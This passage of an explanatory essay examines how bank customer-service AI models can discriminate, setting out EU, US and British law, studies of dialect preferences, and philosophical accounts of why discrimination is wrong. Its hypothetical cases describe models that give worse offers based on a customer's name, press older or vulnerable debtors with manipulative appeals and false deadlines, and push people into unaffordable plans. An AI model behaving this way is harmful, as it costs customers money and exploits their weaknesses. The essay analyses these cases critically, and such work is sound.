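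The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies but isn't mainly a discrimination law. It has banned some practices since 2 February 2025, including AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm. A collections model that pushed desperate debtors into plans they couldn't afford might fall under this ban. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

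The Act's stricter duties, such as checking data for bias, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, but probably not a chatbot that only answers questions about fees. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the duties would start for these uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date until as late as 2 December 2027. Companies have to follow the discrimination laws whichever date applies.

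### Why the four-fifths rule doesn't settle the question

Some audits count a model as fair if its adverse impact ratio is at least 0.80. This figure comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978, under which a ratio below four-fifths was generally evidence of adverse impact. The threshold was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and smaller differences could still count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant.

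Disparate treatment is unlawful in any amount, so the ratio is irrelevant to it. Suppose a model waives the fee for 90% of customers with white-sounding names and 75% of those with Black-sounding names. The ratio is 0.83, above the cut-off. But if the cases are identical apart from the name, 15 of every 100 customers with Black-sounding names lose a waiver because of their name, and a lender can't defend that by pointing to the 75 who received one.

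The ratio is also hard to apply to text because it needs a yes-or-no outcome, and most features of a reply are matters of degree. Suppose an auditor rates the warmth of 100 replies to each group from 1 to 5. In one group, 95 replies score at least 3 and 50 score at least 4. In the other, the numbers are 90 and 30. The ratio is 0.95 if a reply counts as warm at 3 or above and 0.60 if it counts as warm only at 4 or above, so the auditor can make the model pass or fail by choosing the cutoff.

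The ratio can still help a bank decide which gaps to examine first, but passing it doesn't protect the bank under any of the laws described here.

### The four differences under each law

The table covers the case where a well-designed test has shown that Washington's name caused the differences between her reply and Walsh's. If dialect caused the differences instead, the American claims would be weaker, while the British and EU claims could proceed as indirect discrimination.

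| Law | Tone | Remedy | Offer | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law (ECOA) | Doubtful alone, useful as evidence | Probably unlawful, even for $15 | Probably unlawful if both customers qualify | Probably unlawful, since collection is covered |
| US Fair Housing Act (home loans and rentals only) | Unlawful if a statement about a sale or rental shows a racial preference | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful, including steering | Probably unlawful if it affects the terms or service |
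| Section 1981 | Rarely enough | Unlawful if intentional | Unlawful if intentional | Uncertain unless it affects the contract |
| US public accommodations law | Banks not covered federally; possible claim in California if intentional | Same | Same | Same |
| Britain's Equality Act | Can be unlawful as a worse manner of service | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if harsher than usual |
| EU discrimination law | Can be unlawful, especially if demeaning | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
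| EU AI Act | No specific rule | No specific rule | Stricter duties if the system assesses creditworthiness | Banned if it exploits a vulnerability and is likely to cause significant harm |

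## When treating customers differently is ethically wrong

A difference between two replies is not enough to show that a bank did anything wrong. A customer who writes to her bank in Spanish usually wants a reply in Spanish, and another customer may ask for simpler wording. The bank would serve both badly by sending them its standard English paragraph.

Tonneau and colleagues distinguish personalization, which adapts a response to the user, from bias, which they define as a difference between groups when identity should not affect the outcome. This distinction settles the late-fee case, because the name Washington has no bearing on whether a customer deserves a waiver. It is less helpful for tone and wording, where people disagree about whether identity should matter.

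When a reply is adapted to a customer, it helps to ask what prompted the adaptation. Replying in Spanish to a Spanish message responds to something the customer did, but replying in Spanish to an English message signed "García" relies on a guess about people with that surname, and it may annoy the customer even if they speak Spanish. Similarly, simple wording helps a customer who asked for it, but simplifying a reply because the customer wrote in AAVE is stereotyping.

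It matters whether the customer chose the adaptation, because she knows what she wants and can change her mind. But a bank doesn't need explicit permission to answer in the language the customer wrote in. The choice also covers only what she asked for, so a customer who asks for plain wording hasn't agreed to hear about fewer repayment plans. A bank could check whether the preference affects what she is offered by sending the same request with and without it and comparing the credits and options in the replies.

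### What speakers of a dialect want

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans how they would want a model to write in seven situations, including a customer service chat. Participants could choose mainstream English, AAVE, automatic matching of the user's dialect, an option to switch, or no preference. Most answers favoured mainstream English or the option to switch. Participants leaned towards mainstream English in formal settings and were more open to AAVE in casual ones, such as text messages.

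The preference for mainstream English doesn't seem to be due to poor imitations of AAVE. Another 228 Black Americans rated passages that models had continued in AAVE, and on average they found most of them neither mocking nor offensive, though they rated Llama 3's continuations of tweets as slightly mocking. Some passages from every model received the worst possible rating, so a bank that adopted AAVE would probably offend some customers even if the average rating was good.

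*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour as well as opinions in an experiment with 498 AAVE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated assistant suggested answers in standard English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Both groups relied more on the standard English assistant, although the researchers had expected people to trust and rely more on the one that wrote like them. AAVE speakers also trusted the standard English assistant more and preferred it. Speakers of queer slang had no clear preference, but felt more of a personal connection with the assistant that used slang.

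Neither study tested real customer service, and a bank can't infer what a particular customer wants from an average. But the results are good evidence against automatically copying a customer's dialect. Standard English with an option to switch is a better default.

A customer can want a standard English reply and still want the bank to understand and respect her own English. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, earlier research found that Black users are hurt when models correct their dialect, and the problem is worst when a model edits or continues the user's text. A bank that helps customers draft complaints should therefore leave their dialect alone unless they ask for a change.

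Developers also influence which dialect a model uses by default during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models discourage a model from replying in AAVE to messages written in AAVE. This matches what many people want from a bank, but it could make a model worse at using the dialect when someone asks for it. *Rejected Dialects* argues that speakers of the dialect should have the power to decide.

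### Harm, respect and equal standing

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. The simplest answer is that it harms people. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* attributes to Lippert-Rasmussen and Arneson, gives the most weight to harms to people who are already badly off, including small harms that add up across society.

The usual objection is a case of discrimination that harms nobody. Suppose a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but he hides his motive and she soon finds a better-paid job. She is better off overall, yet he still seems to have wronged her. One reply is that people should follow a rule against discrimination even in harmless cases, because following it consistently prevents more harm than judging each case separately. That reply suits a bank, which can't work out the consequences of every message before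 sending it.

Hellman (2014) argues in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. An act demeans someone if it expresses that she is of lesser moral worth and comes from a person or institution with power over her. Hellman compares segregated buses in the American South with a school bus rule that seats teenagers at the back. Both rules sort passengers, but only segregation expressed that some of them were inferior. Segregation demeaned Rosa Parks when she refused to move, whether or not she felt inferior, because the meaning of an act doesn't depend on how its target feels.

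Whether an act demeans someone also doesn't depend on what the discriminator intended, so Hellman's account is easier to apply to a language model than theories that require contempt or faulty reasoning. Its weakness is that many unequal replies express very little. A correct but cool message has no obvious racial meaning, and Washington never sees the warmer one that Walsh received. Hellman does allow that an act can also demean someone by failing to give that person's interests enough weight, but only if a lot is at stake, such as a job or the right to marry, and she writes that "everyday thoughtlessness will not suffice."

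The third approach starts from equal standing. Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, finds it compelling that discrimination is wrong when it unjustly subordinates some people to others. But Moreau thinks this leaves something out. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, a chapter of the book *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau argues that discrimination can also deny people deliberative freedom, which is the freedom to make decisions about their lives without having to treat a trait such as race, or other people's assumptions about it, as a cost. (A third possible wrong is to deny people goods they need to take part in society as equals.)

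Moreau's example is a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for two men. Another shop gave them a cake for free, but they didn't think this made up for the refusal. Moreau suggests that the refusal had forced them to think about their sexuality, and other people's views of it, while planning their wedding.

People don't have a right to be free of every such burden. A believer whose faith requires an expensive pilgrimage, for example, can't expect others to pay for it. Moreau thinks much depends on whether a burden comes from a person's own choices or from other people's assumptions about that person. It also matters how widespread the burden is, how important the affected choices are, and what other people stand to lose.

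Sangiovanni objects in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that deliberative freedom isn't a separate reason to oppose discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that whether a trait is constantly on someone's mind seems to depend on how widely society holds it against her, which is already a matter of subordination. The objection is plausible, but it is more about why discrimination is wrong than whether it is wrong.

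### Applying the accounts to four cases

In each case below, the customers differ only in the characteristic described.

| Case | Does it harm? | Does it demean? | Does it deny equal standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colder tone, same remedy | Slightly | Only if the tone is condescending | Possibly, if customers suspect the reason |
| Warmer tone, worse offer | Yes | Doubtful for small sums | Yes, if it adds to a wider pattern |
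| Dearer offer based on inferred wealth | Yes, but mostly to people who can afford it | No | Probably not |
| Stronger pressure on older customers | Yes, if they pay more than they can afford | Yes, if it seriously disregards their interests | Yes, if it treats age as a weakness |

**Colder tone.** If Walsh and Washington both get $35 back but Washington's reply is slightly cooler, the harm is small, and Hellman would probably class the coolness as thoughtlessness. Moreau's account gives the strongest objection, because Washington may wonder whether the bank is curt with everyone or only with people who have names like hers, and next time she might sign with an initial. Shiffrin (2020), in *Burdens On Deliberative Freedom Book Forum*, describes being forced to think about how one's identity affects other people's decisions as an intrusion into freedom of thought. A single cool reply is a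 minor intrusion, but it would be more serious for someone who gets such replies everywhere.

Suppose Washington gets a friendly message and $20, while Walsh gets a brisk one and $35. The wrong is clearest on the harm account, because Washington is $15 worse off and the friendly tone may make her less likely to object. It is less certain on Hellman's account, because the message sounds respectful and $15 is a small loss. Washington doesn't know about the gap, so it doesn't weigh on her mind. But deliberative freedom also requires real options, and Moreau points out that people aren't free to choose if they only have the illusion of an option. Washington mistakenly thinks she is deciding whether to accept the bank's best offer.

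A model that recommends expensive flights to people who seem wealthy may cost them money, but it doesn't treat them as inferior or add to a long history of exclusion. This isn't serious discrimination under any of the three accounts. It can still be wrong if the customer asked for the cheapest flight, because the model didn't do what she asked, whatever her income. Assuming that a customer is poor is a different case. If a bank's model infers from the name Washington that a customer is poor and offers her only the bank's worst credit card, the bank harms someone who may already be disadvantaged and limits her choices because of a stereotype.

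Suppose a model sends more urgent payment demands to older customers because they tend to comply. Some may pay the bank before buying medicine. Whether this is demeaning depends partly on the wording. Hellman argues that suggesting that someone lacks a particular ability isn't necessarily disrespectful, so a reminder that assumes an older customer is forgetful may be insulting without being demeaning. Using a customer's supposed forgetfulness to extract money is worse, because it disregards the customer's interests when they may have a lot to lose.

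The three accounts conflict most over the first two cases. If discrimination is wrong only because it harms people, a bank should fix the $15 gap before the tone. If it is wrong because it demeans them, a condescending message with a full refund could be worse than a polite one with a smaller credit. It seems best to count all of these as wrongs and not let a good result on one offset a bad result on another, so a warm message would not make up for Washington's missing $15.

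### Exploiting a weakness

The pressure case also involves manipulation, which is wrong even when it isn't discriminatory. A bank that invented deadlines for every customer would be misleading them all, even though it treated every group alike.

A model can also manipulate someone without stereotyping a group. It might detect from a customer's words that she is lonely, panicking or confused, and choose the appeal most likely to work on her. Stereotyping often goes wrong because the guess about the person is false, but a correct guess can make manipulation worse by making the pressure more effective. For example, the simulated debtors who acted helpless agreed to more plans they couldn't sustain.

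The bank may act on signs of weakness. If a customer seems confused, the model can write more clearly, give her more time or offer a conversation with a person. These responses help her make her own decision, whereas a false deadline works by preventing her from thinking it through. One useful test is whether the bank could tell her why it wrote to her this way. It could say "We explained the plan again because you seemed unsure", but not "We mentioned your grandchildren because you seemed lonely".

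This test doesn't settle every case. An honest warning about a real deadline may frighten an anxious customer more than it frightens other customers, but leaving it out could cost her money. The bank should still warn her, but calmly, and tell her what her options are.

### Arbitrary decisions at scale

Suppose a model refuses to waive a $35 fee because of a quirk in the customer's phrasing that has nothing to do with her group. She loses the money for no good reason, but the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision like this doesn't wrong anyone.

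They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and conclude that the most plausible complaint is that the decision-maker used a method poorly suited to its own goals. For example, a lender that wants to make money might reject people who would have repaid. But applicants have no general right to a lender that pursues its own interests efficiently. Demanding that the lender treat like cases alike doesn't help, because people are alike only in relation to some purpose. If that purpose is the lender's profit, the demand just repeats the complaint that the lender's method serves its goals poorly.

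Promises are an important exception. If an employer announces its criteria and people rely on them, it may wrong those people by using different criteria. This exception covers a lot of customer service. A bank that advertises that it waives the first late fee breaks its promise if its model refuses the waiver, even if the refusal was random. Creel and Hellman's argument is stronger for favours the bank never promised.

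Creel and Hellman's view changes when many companies use the same system, or different systems trained on similar data. If one lender rejects someone for an arbitrary reason, she can normally try another. If all the lenders' systems share the same flaw, she may be unable to borrow anywhere. Creel and Hellman think the main wrong is excluding people from important opportunities. They argue that this would need a strong justification even if the system had a sensible reason for it, and that an arbitrary system has no such justification.

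They suggest making some decisions less uniform. Suppose ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate model finds all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, Juan and Alice both have a chance.

This gives a bank a reason to distinguish instability caused by random sampling from instability caused by a customer's usual way of writing. A customer refused because of random sampling may succeed by asking again, but one refused because of how she writes may get the same refusal next time, and from other companies that use the same model. That makes the second kind more worrying, although it may look more consistent in an audit. Randomness is still only a partial remedy for late-fee decisions. Some job applicants have to miss out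 because jobs are scarce, but a bank can usually afford to waive every fee that should be waived. A clearer rule would prevent some mistakes that randomness would only spread among customers.

A bank whose errors are random and affect all groups alike has a good defense against a charge of discrimination, but that doesn't justify refusing a customer who should have got her money back. Equal error rates can also have unequal effects. A wrongly refused $35 matters more to someone with only $50 in her account, and a customer with little free time is less likely to appeal. Priest recommends reporting group gaps and individual instability as separate outcomes, so that a good result on the first doesn't hide a bad result on the second.

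### Do small gaps add up?

Is a gap of half a percentage point, like those in Priest's complaint audit, too small to matter?

Suppose a customer asks various companies for a refund or waiver ten times a year for 50 years, and each is worth $35. The companies' models grant 9.0% of requests from one group and 8.5% from another. Over 500 requests, the first group's customers get an average of 45 waivers each and the second group's get 42.5. The difference is

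2.5 × $35 = $87.50

or $1.75 a year. For a single customer, this is close to trivial even after 50 years. Across a million customers, it is $1.75 million a year, which one group loses for no good reason.

Random variation would affect individual customers more often. Suppose 4% of decisions depend on which group's style the customer uses, as in the earlier sample-size example. A customer in the second group would then lose about 11 waivers that she would have got with the other style, but she would also gain about nine that she would not have got with it, which leaves the same gap of 2.5.

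The calculation probably overstates how far gaps add up, because it assumes that every company's model favours the same group. Tonneau and colleagues found that which group is favoured often depends on the model and the identity cue, so some gaps would offset others. But the calculation also counts only the waivers themselves, and a refused waiver can lead to an overdraft, another fee and a worse credit record. A half-point gap in access to mortgages would cost far more than $87.50 per person.

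The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if each act contributes almost nothing to a group's disadvantage, it is hard to blame anyone for the total. This is a serious obstacle to blaming one clerk who is slightly less generous to Black customers. A bank that answers millions of messages, or a developer whose model many banks use, is easier to blame because a single change could remove much of the gap in treatment.

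A small average gap is therefore worth fixing if the fix is easy and doesn't make the model worse in other ways, but it may be less urgent than frequent mistakes that harm people more. Demeaning messages need to be considered separately because an average can hide them. If a bank sends ten million messages a year and one in 10,000 insults a customer because of her race, the average tone will barely change, but the bank will have insulted 1,000 people.
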